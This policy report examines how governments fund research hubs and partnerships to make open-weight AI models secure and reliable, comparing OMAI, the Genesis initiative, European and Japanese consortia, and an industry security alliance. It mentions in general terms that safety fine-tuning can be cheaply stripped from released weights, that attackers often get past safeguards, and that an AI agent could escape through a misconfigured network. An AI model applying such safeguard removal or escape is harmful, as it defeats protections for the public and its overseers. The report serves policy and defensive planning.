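# Publicly funded research hubs and public-private partnerships for secure and reliable open-weight AI models

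## What open-weight models are and why governments fund work on them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Whoever has them can run the model on their own machines, change it and pass it on. With most well-known chatbots, the company keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send in questions and get answers.

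Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Meta, NVIDIA and Amazon all publish open-weight models. Governments have also begun to support them. For example, the US Department of Energy runs the Genesis Open Models Initiative. Whether governments should fund this work, and which parts, depends largely on what work private developers are not doing.

### Weights, training and safeguards

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights are numbers, initially random, that set how strongly each part of the input affects the prediction. During training, the developer's computers give the model a passage, compare its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the guess. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, chemistry and programming. Small models have fewer than a billion weights. The largest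 model that Chinese laboratories released in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

A freshly trained model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as sample conversations in which an assistant answers politely and declines to help build a weapon. The resulting tendency to refuse is a safeguard, a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, and it is stored in the weights. Other safeguards are part of the surrounding software, such as filters on incoming questions and outgoing answers, and a system that flags accounts with a suspicious pattern of requests.

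Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that developers often call a release "open" when they have shared only the weights and withheld the training data or full code. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and methods. Outsiders who have only the weights can run and alter a model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. Sources use these terms loosely, which can confuse readers of policy documents. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) calls a model "fully open" if it has a recognised open-source licence, whatever else the developer withholds. Amazon (2026) announced its Ergo model as "fully open-weights", which refers only to the weights.

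### Security, reliability and functionality

People who want "better" open models may want more security, reliability or functionality. Security is resistance to misuse, tampering, hidden malicious behaviour and attacks on the model's files or software. For example, a model is secure in one respect if it still refuses to help with a pathogen after a stranger has spent a week training it to comply. Reliability is how consistently a model does its intended task correctly, including after someone has adapted it. A hospital that uses a model to extract dosages from discharge letters wants the right dosage from every letter. Functionality is what the model can usefully do for the people who run it, such as fixing a bug in a large piece of software.

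Progress in one area does not always bring progress in another. Ergo solves 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, at the first attempt, but it scores only 21.3% on a test of scientific work.

Improving a model in one respect can also make it worse in another. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's trained-in refusals, according to research that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews, and Özcan and colleagues add that standard evaluations often fail to detect the damage. The hospital that teaches a model to read its letters may therefore make it more useful but less secure without noticing. Conversely, removing a model's knowledge of pathogens does not help it read discharge letters and may make it less useful to a vaccine researcher. A funding programme that asks only for "better open models" could easily end up funding improvements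 in functionality alone.

### What changes once the weights are public

Companies that run their models as a service use several layers of safeguards. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that if one fails, the others still work. A developer that publishes its model's weights controls only the safeguards built in during training.

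Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses the software around it, so they can leave out external filters. Refusals trained into the weights are only slightly harder to remove. *Public Safety*, a chapter of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's 2024 report on open weights, cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while preserving its performance. Although that model is now old, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove.

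A developer also cannot recall a model once its weights are published. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in its hosted service can change the service for every customer at once. If it has published the weights, it can release a corrected version, but the faulty copies people have saved remain. Licences do not make up for this loss of control. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence terms prohibited.

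Releasing a model's weights also removes oversight of how it is used. The operator of a hosted service can detect an account that asks fifty suspicious questions in an evening, but nobody can monitor a model running in a private data centre this way. NTIA observed that even modifications are hard to monitor unless the person who made them uploads the result. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), which supports open release, concedes that weights pass beyond any single developer's control and that modified versions can be difficult to trace.

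These measures do not make company-run services fully secure. The *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. Researchers have also removed protections from a closed model through the fine-tuning service its developer sold. But in such cases the company can detect the misuse, fix the vulnerability and suspend the account.

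### What users gain

Open-weight models appeal to users mainly because the developer does not keep central control over them. Customers told Amazon that they wanted to run models on their own hardware and customise them with their own data. NTIA noted that firms can use these models for cyber defence, analysing sensitive records without sending them to an outside provider. It also expected specialists to build better safeguards for their own setting than a general developer would. For instance, a company making an online therapy chatbot can add filters for harmful mental-health content that the original developer had not considered.

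Being able to inspect a model matters most to scientists and auditors. Researchers can archive a set of weights, test it independently and run it again later, which is difficult when a provider controls the only copy. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for signs that their authors had used language models in the research itself. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight one. Dunivin cautions against taking this as a turn to open science, because much of the recent growth came from good Chinese models that happen to be open-weight.

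People defending against cyberattacks sometimes need open models urgently. According to the Linux Foundation, when attackers targeted Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models, its staff could not use closed models to respond, so they used open ones to analyse and repair the damage. This is a concrete example of a benefit that people usually claim only in general terms. However, the foundation campaigns for open models, and a single incident does not show how often defenders need them.

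In 2024 NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and it recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act if capabilities grew. It reasoned in part that no model at the time, open or closed, gave someone trying to build a weapon more help than the internet did. That judgement applies only to the models of 2024, but the benefits NTIA listed have not changed, and released weights still cannot be recalled.

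### Who makes the leading models in late 2026

Chinese companies' models account for most downloads of open-weight language models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million. Downloads are a rough measure of use because automated systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a firm that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts only once. Chinese models also led on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, where they handled 72.7% of the observable open-model traffic in January 2026.

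Competition increased in the autumn, but the order of the leading developers did not change. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) that Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek held most of the places on Hugging Face's popularity list at the end of November, and that developers had built more than 170,000 further models on Qwen. Thinking Machines, Mistral, Meta, NVIDIA and Reflection all released models that drew attention. Moonshot AI then published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open-weight model in the world by number of parameters, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December.

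The two newest open-weight models are Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo. In Amazon's own comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models on eight of the twelve tests and Ergo leads on the other four, three of which are private tests that Amazon designed. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months on many measures, and by more on scientific work.

Just 1.5% of the model repositories on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's report on the site's summer survey, so publicly funded work on a handful of models could reach most users. Most American models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, so a Western government that funds only its own country's developers will miss much of what its companies run.

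### The case for public money

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep non-payers out. A freely downloadable improvement to a model closely fits this description. Suppose finding and fixing the hidden flaws in a popular model would cost $20 million and save each of 1,000 companies $50,000. Together they would save $50 million, so the work is worth doing. But no single company will spend $20 million to save $50,000, and each knows it can download the repaired model if somebody else pays. In general, the work is worthwhile when the total benefit to all users exceeds the cost, but nobody does it alone when each user's own benefit is smaller than the cost.

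A developer that gives its weights away pays to make the model safer but cannot charge for the result. In the opinion article *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) writes that some open-weight laboratories report trouble raising capital for this reason. Hedlin calls for tens of billions of dollars in federal support.

The case for public funding is even stronger for protection against misuse, because the people who benefit often do not use the model. The victim of a cyberattack has no contract with the developer whose model the attacker adapted, and few customers who pay for a model that writes good code will pay extra for one that criminals cannot retrain. Victims may live in any country, so the *Singapore Consensus* treats preventing the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest. For the same reason, governments, like companies,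 can wait for one another to pay.

Firms already invest heavily in open models, usually because an open model helps them sell something else. NVIDIA and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company, and Hugging Face's analysts noted that many of these models were tuned to show off the two firms' own chips. Companies also work together on security through the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the Linux Foundation joined in July 2026. The alliance lists more than thirty members, including Cisco and Siemens, but no governments. NVIDIA contributed a free framework for testing and auditing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

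If the public-good argument holds, companies will still do some of this work, but they will do most where they can earn a return. They will put functionality first, then the reliability their customers notice, and resistance to tampering last. The evidence for this is thin, but none of the twelve tests in Amazon's comparison measures how well Ergo's safeguards survive retraining.

**Public money may displace private money.** If a government pays a company to build a model that the company would have built anyway, the spending adds nothing. Hedlin expects that a federal promise to buy would instead attract private investors, but he offers no measurements to support this forecast. The risk of displacement is surely greatest for general-purpose models, which at least half a dozen well-funded Western companies are already building, and smallest for work that has no paying customer. A funder can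 reduce the risk by asking applicants what they would do without the grant, though applicants have a strong incentive to slant their answers.

**Better open models also help attackers.** This is the most serious objection, and recent evidence supports it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Defenders gained from the same kind of ability in the Hugging Face incident, but that benefit does not remove the risk.

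A publicly funded open-weight model gives attackers little that is new unless it is stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people can already download. Attackers would permanently keep whatever a stronger model added. Research on safeguards carries less risk of helping attackers, but NTIA noted that experiments on open weights can also reveal ways to attack closed models.

Safeguard research has a different weakness, which advocates of national programmes tend to overlook. An attacker will choose the least protected model that can do the job. Tamper-resistant weights from an American laboratory do little to prevent misuse if an equally capable Chinese model lacks that protection. Hedlin argues that the United States should share its methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Some such sharing seems necessary for the spending to be worthwhile. Protection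 against hidden flaws and unreliable behaviour is easier to justify on national grounds, since whoever runs the improved model benefits regardless of what other developers do.

### Hubs, partnerships, grants and purchases

Governments can pay for this work in several ways. With an ordinary grant, an agency funds a university team to carry out a defined project, such as developing a new method for detecting tampering. The team publishes its work, and the relationship ends when the funding does. With a purchase, a ministry specifies what it wants, pays on delivery and lets the supplier decide how to produce it. Hedlin's proposed federal commitment is closer to a purchase than to a partnership, because the government would pay only for finished models that met set criteria and would take no share in the companies.

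In a public-private partnership, government and private bodies both commit resources and share decisions, risks or results. For example, a ministry might supply cash and a chip company computing time, with both voting on which models to test. A ministry paying a company is not by itself a partnership, and neither is an alliance of companies to which no public body has committed anything.

A research hub is a lasting organisation or consortium that shares money, computing power, staff or data across several institutions for a common research programme. It can be a public-private partnership or a group of universities funded entirely by public money. It differs from a grant mainly in that it lasts. Attackers keep working on a model for as long as copies exist, and new models arrive every few months, so a safeguard that worked when a project ended may fail months later. Safeguards therefore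 need retesting by an organisation that still has the staff and computers to do it. However, a permanent body costs more than a three-year project and is harder to close if it performs poorly.

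## Choosing who runs the hub and who has a say

Whoever runs a hub decides which models its staff work on, which tests count and what the public gets to see. Organisations already build or protect open models under four arrangements: a nonprofit leads, a national laboratory programme works with a company, universities team up with supercomputing centres, or companies form an alliance. The choice of who runs the hub matters most when one partner would profit from a particular decision.

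### A nonprofit with public and corporate money

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, leads a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). The US National Science Foundation is contributing $75 million and the chip maker NVIDIA $77 million. Ai2 (2025) named Noah Smith, who works both there and at the University of Washington, as principal investigator. Researchers at that university and three others in Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico share the work. One company supplies the machines and another manages them.

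Ai2 and the universities choose the daily work within the project that NSF approved. The first applications are developing new materials, predicting what proteins do, and correcting "core weaknesses" in language models. NSF and Ai2 announced no work on resistance to misuse, although it could count as correcting a core weakness.

Neither organisation has stated who will own the models or what rights NVIDIA gets for its money. Under the usual terms of a US research award, the recipient keeps its copyrights and patents, and the government receives a licence to use them. Ownership matters less here than elsewhere because OMAI's models are to be fully open. Ai2 normally publishes its training data, code, evaluations and documentation along with the weights, so another laboratory could rebuild a model without asking permission.

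A nonprofit such as Ai2 has no shareholders who want a return from the model, but it still needs funders. NVIDIA is providing just over half of OMAI's money. Ai2 will need more money when the award runs out, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with potential funders.

### A national laboratory programme with a company

In the Genesis Open Models Initiative, the US Department of Energy supplies scientific data and expertise, and a company builds the model. Arcee AI, an American developer of open-weight models, is the first industry partner. The first model, Genesis-Science-1, is meant to carry out long computing jobs for scientists, such as repairing old simulation code or working out why a run failed.

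Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes how Arcee and the national laboratories divide the work. Arcee finds the computing power, curates the data, and trains, evaluates and releases the model. Scientists at the laboratories provide reviewed data, define typical research tasks, design evaluations and check the results. Arcee did not say what, if anything, the government is paying.

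Outside contributors keep ownership of what they share and set the terms for its use, according to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026). It is less clear who will own the finished weights. The wider Genesis Mission is the Department of Energy's national programme for AI in science. For its funding awards, the department's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a* leaves the division of intellectual property to a separate agreement between the partners.

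The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* promises the weights, a technical report and some public demonstration materials, but not the training data, so Genesis-Science-1 would be open-weight but not fully open. This is partly because contributors can set their own terms. A company may let Arcee train on experimental logs that it would never publish.

The Department of Energy (2026) invites universities, companies, laboratories and nonprofits to contribute through two tracks. The foundation track covers scientific text, code and structured collections for the early stages of training. The post-training track covers worked examples, simulated research environments, tests and scoring rubrics. Developers can separately offer whole open-weight models, and infrastructure providers can offer computing capacity at any time.

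The first window for foundation data closed on 14 August 2026, and selected contributors had to deliver by 28 August. The dates for post-training material were 25 August and 14 September. The department expects to open new windows every three months. Two weeks is a short time to judge an application and receive the data, especially if someone also has to consider what a model could learn to do from it.

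Applications pass through five gates in order: scientific fit, "rights and handling", whether experts and evaluations are ready, technical integration, and the final choice of what enters the program. The department has named the gates without publishing criteria for them, but the application form gives some idea of what reviewers look for. Applicants describe their scientific work and why it matters, propose terms of use, list what material is ready and name the experts who can support it. They upload no scientific material at this stage.

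Arcee's July announcement left it unclear who would make the final choice. In August the department added that it governs the process, with input from academic, laboratory and industry partners. This is an improvement, because readers of the July announcement could have thought that Arcee picked its own data and tests.

None of the five gates explicitly requires misuse testing. A reviewer could object to a dangerous virology dataset under "rights and handling", but nothing published requires anyone to look for one. The gates also apply to contributions, not the finished model. Several harmless datasets could together teach a model something dangerous, so the initiative would also need to test the finished model before releasing its weights.

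The department's later documents do not fill the gap. When the Department of Energy (2026) launched the initiative on 7 August, it asked that contributed models have transparent provenance, meaning a record of where they came from, but it did not mention misuse. In its description of Genesis-Science-1, the department promises that people will approve decisions about safety, security and publication, but in context this refers to what the model does during a research job and is not a condition for publishing the weights.

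Other parts of the Genesis Mission do test models for safety. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, lists safety among the properties the team's benchmarks measure. *What is ModCon?* (2026), a set of department slides from the same month, describes automated agents that attack a model to find its vulnerabilities and others that defend it. Five of the department's model-building teams listed adversarial evaluation among their top research needs. Both documents predate the open models initiative, and neither links these tests to the initiative's gates.

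The department could therefore add a misuse gate with staff it already has. The omission is harder to defend because the initiative covers biology. The Institute for Law & AI had already called the Genesis Mission an opportunity to modernise federal oversight of research with both peaceful and harmful uses.

### Universities and supercomputing centres

Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which provided its Alps supercomputer. University researchers led the design. In September 2025 they released the first version under a licence that allows commercial use, along with the training code, the methods and the means to reconstruct the training data. The telecoms company Swisscom is a partner and offers Apertus to its customers, but the public institutions run the project.

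OpenEuroLLM brings together 20 European universities, companies and supercomputing centres. They began work in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the European Union's Digital Europe Programme. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project and chose a co-leader from Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory owned by the chip maker AMD. Under the usual EU grant rules, each partner owns what it produces. The partners plan to publish their models with the data, code and evaluations. They get much of their computing time through separate allocations on the EU's shared supercomputers, so a late allocation can leave newly hired researchers waiting.

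Japan's National Institute of Informatics opened its Research and Development Center for Large Language Models in April 2024 with money from the education ministry. The centre grew out of LLM-jp, a study group that has attracted more than a thousand researchers from universities and companies. Its working groups divide up the research, and one covers safety. Members agree to publish their models, data, tools, discussions and failed attempts.

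Few developers publish their failures, and researchers on safeguards would benefit if more did. When a team spends six months on a tamper-resistance method that fails, publishing the result can save the next team from repeating the work. It may also show attackers which weakness to exploit, so a consortium that promises to publish everything still needs a rule for delaying the few results that would mainly help attackers.

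These consortia suit work that depends on outsiders being able to inspect the whole model, but they are less suited to keeping safeguards up to date. Universities reward new papers more than retesting existing defences, and doctoral students who maintain the test software leave when they graduate. A consortium that maintains safeguards needs permanent engineers as well as researchers.

### An industry alliance under a foundation

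NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop open tools for protecting AI systems. Membership passed 120 within about a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

Members contribute tools and research, much of which they had already developed. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists Hugging Face's safe file format for weights, Microsoft's bug-finding system and HPE's method for verifying the identity of AI agents. Each member decides what to share.

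On 2 September, the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts software projects shared by competing companies. In *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) had found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed the group, and expects other firms to be more willing to contribute because of the move.

The move settles who hosts the alliance but not who makes its decisions. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites companies, researchers and governments to join and help shape guidance for policymakers, but it does not explain how members vote or who sits on a board. Similar bodies publish more about their governance. *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023), which governs another Linux Foundation group, OpenSSF, lets anyone take part in technical work and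 puts the organisation under a governing board. The AI Alliance, a separate coalition, says its boards control finance and legal matters but generally stay out of daily project decisions.

The alliance's main joint project so far is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposed system for confidentially reporting accidents and near misses involving AI. NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation then opened the draft for public discussion in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Companies may report more if their reports are confidential, but outsiders would see only the lessons the exchange chose to publish.

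### Where interests conflict

**A chip maker gains when more people run open models.** NVIDIA provides about half of OMAI's money, founded the security alliance and belongs to the Genesis Mission's consortium of partner companies. A hospital that runs an open model on its own premises has to buy or rent chips, often NVIDIA's. If it uses Google's hosted model instead, the work may run on Google-designed chips. AMD has a similar interest through Silo AI's role in OpenEuroLLM.

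Much of what NVIDIA wants is also good for the public, since reliable and useful models sell chips. Its interests conflict with the public's when the evidence favours delaying a release, or when a hub could make a model run well on a competitor's hardware. In its launch post, NVIDIA urged policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warned against blanket restrictions. It may be right, but a body that judges whether a particular model is safe to release should not depend on a company that earns more when models are released.

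**A company may help choose its own tests.** Arcee builds Genesis-Science-1 and conducts its evaluation. Laboratory scientists design the evaluations and check the results. This is a substantial protection, but Arcee's staff can still learn a great deal about the tests. The post-training track collects held-out evaluations, which are useful only if nobody trains the model on them, and a developer who has seen the questions may unintentionally steer training towards them. The department also takes advice from industry partners on which contributions to accept, and Arcee was the only partner it listed in August.

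**Leading closed-model companies were missing from the alliance at launch.** Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent for unknown reasons. Meta, which publishes open models, is not on NVIDIA's list of inaugural partners either. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major developers need to take part and that the industry needs rules on who is liable when an AI agent exceeds its instructions.

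Their absence is not a general boycott. Techzine lists all three companies as backers of Akrites, a related Linux Foundation project that repairs vulnerable open-source software, and they have signed memoranda with the Genesis consortium. But without them, the alliance lacks their records of attempted misuse, which its incident exchange could use, and has few members with a commercial reason to argue that a particular model should stay closed.

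Including companies that sell access to closed models would create a different conflict of interest, because they benefit when open models face stricter rules. A hub can use their evidence about attacks without giving them a veto over releases.

**The incident exchange may have to judge its own members.** THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) notes that SAFE would admit cloud providers as members and that its reviews would examine whether a cloud partner had undermined the expected protections. If an agent escapes because a provider misconfigured its network, that provider could belong to the group that writes the findings.

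### Remedies and their costs

The most effective remedy is to separate the people who test a model from the people who build or promote it. For Genesis-Science-1, the national laboratories could withhold a third of the test questions from Arcee and run those themselves. Government testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute could run the most sensitive misuse tests.

Separate evaluation takes money and time because the evaluator needs its own engineers and enough computing power to run a trillion-parameter model. Arcee would also find it harder to fix a failure without seeing the test question that caused it. The laboratories could release each hidden test after using it, but they would have to keep writing new ones.

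Publishing votes takes fewer resources. A hub can record who voted to fund a project or approve a release, with a paragraph of reasons and any dissent. Outsiders could then see, for example, whether NVIDIA's representative always votes against delaying a release. But a company that fears embarrassment may move the real discussion to a private call, and an unpatched vulnerability may have to stay secret for a while. Publishing votes after a fixed delay, perhaps 90 days, would reduce both problems.

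Recusal means that a member with a stake in a decision leaves the discussion and does not vote. It works best when few members have the same stake. Suppose a board has nine members and needs five for a valid vote. If NVIDIA and two of its large customers recuse themselves from a decision about chips, six members remain, and two absences would prevent a valid vote. Recusal can also remove the only people who understand the hardware. A board can let recused members answer questions in writing before they leave, and appoint alternates to vote in their place.

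In an alliance of more than 120 companies, many members buy from NVIDIA or sell to its customers, so asking NVIDIA alone to step aside would not remove its influence. Public funders could instead require that people with no commercial tie to the model's supply chain hold a majority of votes on testing and release. Those people would need salaries because, unlike company representatives, independent academics are not paid to read draft standards.

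### When competition law gets in the way

Competition law prohibits rivals from agreeing on prices, dividing up customers or restricting what they sell. Most joint research on safeguards does none of these. For example, three developers can normally jointly fund a study of backdoors (hidden behaviours planted in a model) and publish the results.

The danger grows when the same developers agree that none of them will release a model until it passes a shared tampering test. Their purpose may be safety, but they have also agreed to hold back products. The hub could reduce the risk by publishing the test and letting each company decide on its own what to do with the result. A government could also make the test compulsory. Rivals should avoid exchanging release dates and planned prices, and an alliance should be careful about writing a standard that only its members can meet.

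In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives research partnerships some protection from antitrust law. Courts must weigh a joint venture's benefits against its harm to competition and cannot condemn it automatically. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, they are also liable only for the damage they actually caused, plus costs, instead of the usual triple damages. The Act does not protect partners who exchange price or sales information that their research does not require.

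The European Union automatically exempts many research agreements between competitors that meet certain conditions, including a combined market share of no more than 25% and access to the results for all partners. A partnership above that share may still be legal, but the partners have to justify it themselves. Companies that give their models away have no obvious sales figure to calculate their market share from, so their lawyers may have to estimate it another way.

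Companies that share incident reports with each other could face antitrust claims. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from such claims when they exchanged information about cyber threats. Its original term ended in September 2025, and it has since depended on extensions by Congress, so SAFE needs safeguards that would work without the Act. For example, an independent analyst could receive each company's report and circulate only the technical findings.

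University consortia face little of this, since their members seldom sell competing products. The industry alliance faces the most. It will need lawyers at its more sensitive meetings, which will slow it down.

### A CERN for AI, or a partnership of several countries

Some researchers want governments to build something much larger than any of these hubs. Their usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, where European countries jointly pay for particle accelerators that none of them would build alone.

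The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* sets out such a plan for Europe. The Brussels think tank estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, around two hundred times OMAI's funding. EU countries and close partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada would control the laboratory through a board of representatives. Two independent boards of experts would advise on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and how it should scale up and deploy its systems. Programme directors could fund outside teams, while in-house staff did the work that needed close collaboration and security. The EU could establish the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a legal form it already uses for research partnerships.

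Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a partnership of countries that have strong researchers and some computing power but cannot keep up on their own with the United States or China. Their economic argument is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it, while the cost of running it grows with use. If *n* equal members share a training cost of *F*, each pays *F*/*n* plus its own running costs.

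Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, or $660 million each for ten members paying equal shares. The members would also have to share the cost of a computing cluster, projected at $20.6 billion, and a leading laboratory may need several large runs a year. Abecassis and colleagues warn that these projections are unreliable, but even much lower figures would put such a programme beyond most national research budgets.

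They are also optimistic about recruiting, pointing out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left for California years ago, so we can use it to estimate how many might have a reason to return, but not how many would.

Sharing the cost also creates problems. An efficient partnership would have fewer main sites than members, so some governments would pay for buildings and jobs in other countries. Members could contribute computing time, data or staff instead of cash, but they would have to agree on what a million hours of computing is worth compared with a hospital dataset. If licence rights depend on the size of each contribution, members would be negotiating over future profits whenever they valued one. The partners would also have to share trade secrets, which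 matter more than patents in this field.

In-kind contributions can cause long delays. At ITER, the international fusion project in France, members make different parts of one machine, and defects and late components have added years to the schedule. Abecassis and colleagues want to avoid slow consensus by having governments oversee appointed leaders who can make operational decisions themselves. Governments may find that hard to accept when billions are at stake, but a body that had to consult every member government before each training run would fall behind within months.

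Neither proposal guarantees open weights. Abecassis and colleagues leave the decision to the founding members and assume, for illustration, that those members would license the models. The Centre for Future Generations' proposal lists licensing revenue as a source of funding and calls for strong protection of model weights. This follows from the cost, because a country that has paid $660 million for a model has little reason to let non-members download it for free.

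An international effort to make open models safer could cost far less than one to train a frontier model, because anyone can already download the weights it needs to study. Several countries could fund shared tests and work on safeguards without agreeing to train a model together. They would still disagree over priorities and publication, but a dispute would delay one research programme rather than a multibillion-dollar machine. Such a programme could also invite Chinese developers to join selected work, which would be much harder for a laboratory founded to compete with them.

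### Which form suits which task

These hubs are too new for anyone to compare their results, so the matches below are based on each one's resources and incentives. A government can also combine them, for example by paying a university consortium to develop a safeguard and a national laboratory to try to break it.

| Form | Tasks it suits | Tasks it suits poorly | First condition for public money |
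|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit-led project (OMAI) | Building fully open models; research that others can reproduce | Judging releases in which a major funder has a stake | A published agreement on what corporate funders can decide |
| National laboratory programme with a company (Genesis) | Specialised scientific models; tests that need sensitive data or expertise | Independent evaluation, if the company runs the tests | A misuse test before release, run by staff outside the development team |
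| University and supercomputing consortium (Apertus, OpenEuroLLM, the Japanese centre) | New safeguard methods; neglected languages; inspecting training data | Urgent repairs and repeated retesting | Permanent engineers and reserved computing time |
| Industry alliance under a foundation (Open Secure AI Alliance) | Shared security tools, file formats and incident reporting | Deciding whether members' models are safe to release | A public charter with voting and recusal rules |
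| Multinational laboratory (proposed) | Very large training runs; tests and methods that many countries accept | Fast decisions; free release of expensive models | A written agreement on open release before members pay |

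## Paying for the work

A government can pay researchers for their effort, pay a developer only for a finished result, or offer computers or legal protection instead of cash. These options differ in who bears the cost of failure and in what kind of work they encourage.

| Instrument | What triggers payment | Who bears the risk of failure | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Reports on agreed milestones | Mostly the funder | New ideas that fit the grant period |
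| Matched funding | A partner's contribution | Funder and partner, according to their shares | Work the partner already wants |
| Donated computing time | Approval of a researcher's request | Mostly the researchers, who lose their time | Experiments that suit the donor's machines |
| Advance market commitment | A finished product that meets criteria set beforehand | The developer | Meeting the written criteria |
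| Government purchasing | Delivery of a working product or service | The supplier before the sale, the agency after it | Whatever buyers notice |
| Legal concession | A company's commitment to release models | The public, if a release does harm | Releasing on schedule |

### Research grants

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models and also funds research through grant programmes of different sizes. Its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Universities and nonprofits in any country could apply for £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could pay for 25 projects at the maximum grant or 100 at the minimum grant. Applications closed that August.

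The Alignment Project is larger and pools money from governments, companies and philanthropies. It funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. Its backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen of all applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000.

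Both funds normally pay monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. A team that has won £600,000 for a year's work must therefore cover about £50,000 in salaries and other costs before the first payment arrives. A large university can do this easily, but a three-person nonprofit may not be able to. UK AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

Researchers do not have to succeed to get paid. A team that tests a new defence against tampering can still meet its milestones if the defence fails. If the team cannot finish the work, the funders may end the grant or ask for some of the money back, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Taxpayers and donors therefore bear most of the scientific risk. That seems right for early work on safeguards, because many ideas will fail and no company would pay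 to find out which ones.

Grants are less suited to routine work. Applications to the Alignment Project, for example, must meet all five of its selection criteria, one of which is innovation. Rerunning last year's tampering tests on this month's models would be useful, but a proposal to do so would be hard to justify as innovative.

Donors to a pooled fund may also be able to steer the money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant does not influence the selection process. UK AISI bars the experts who help applicants improve their proposals from the panel that judges them. However, its guidance lets certain funders apply their own additional scoring methods, which a donor could use to favour research that suits it.

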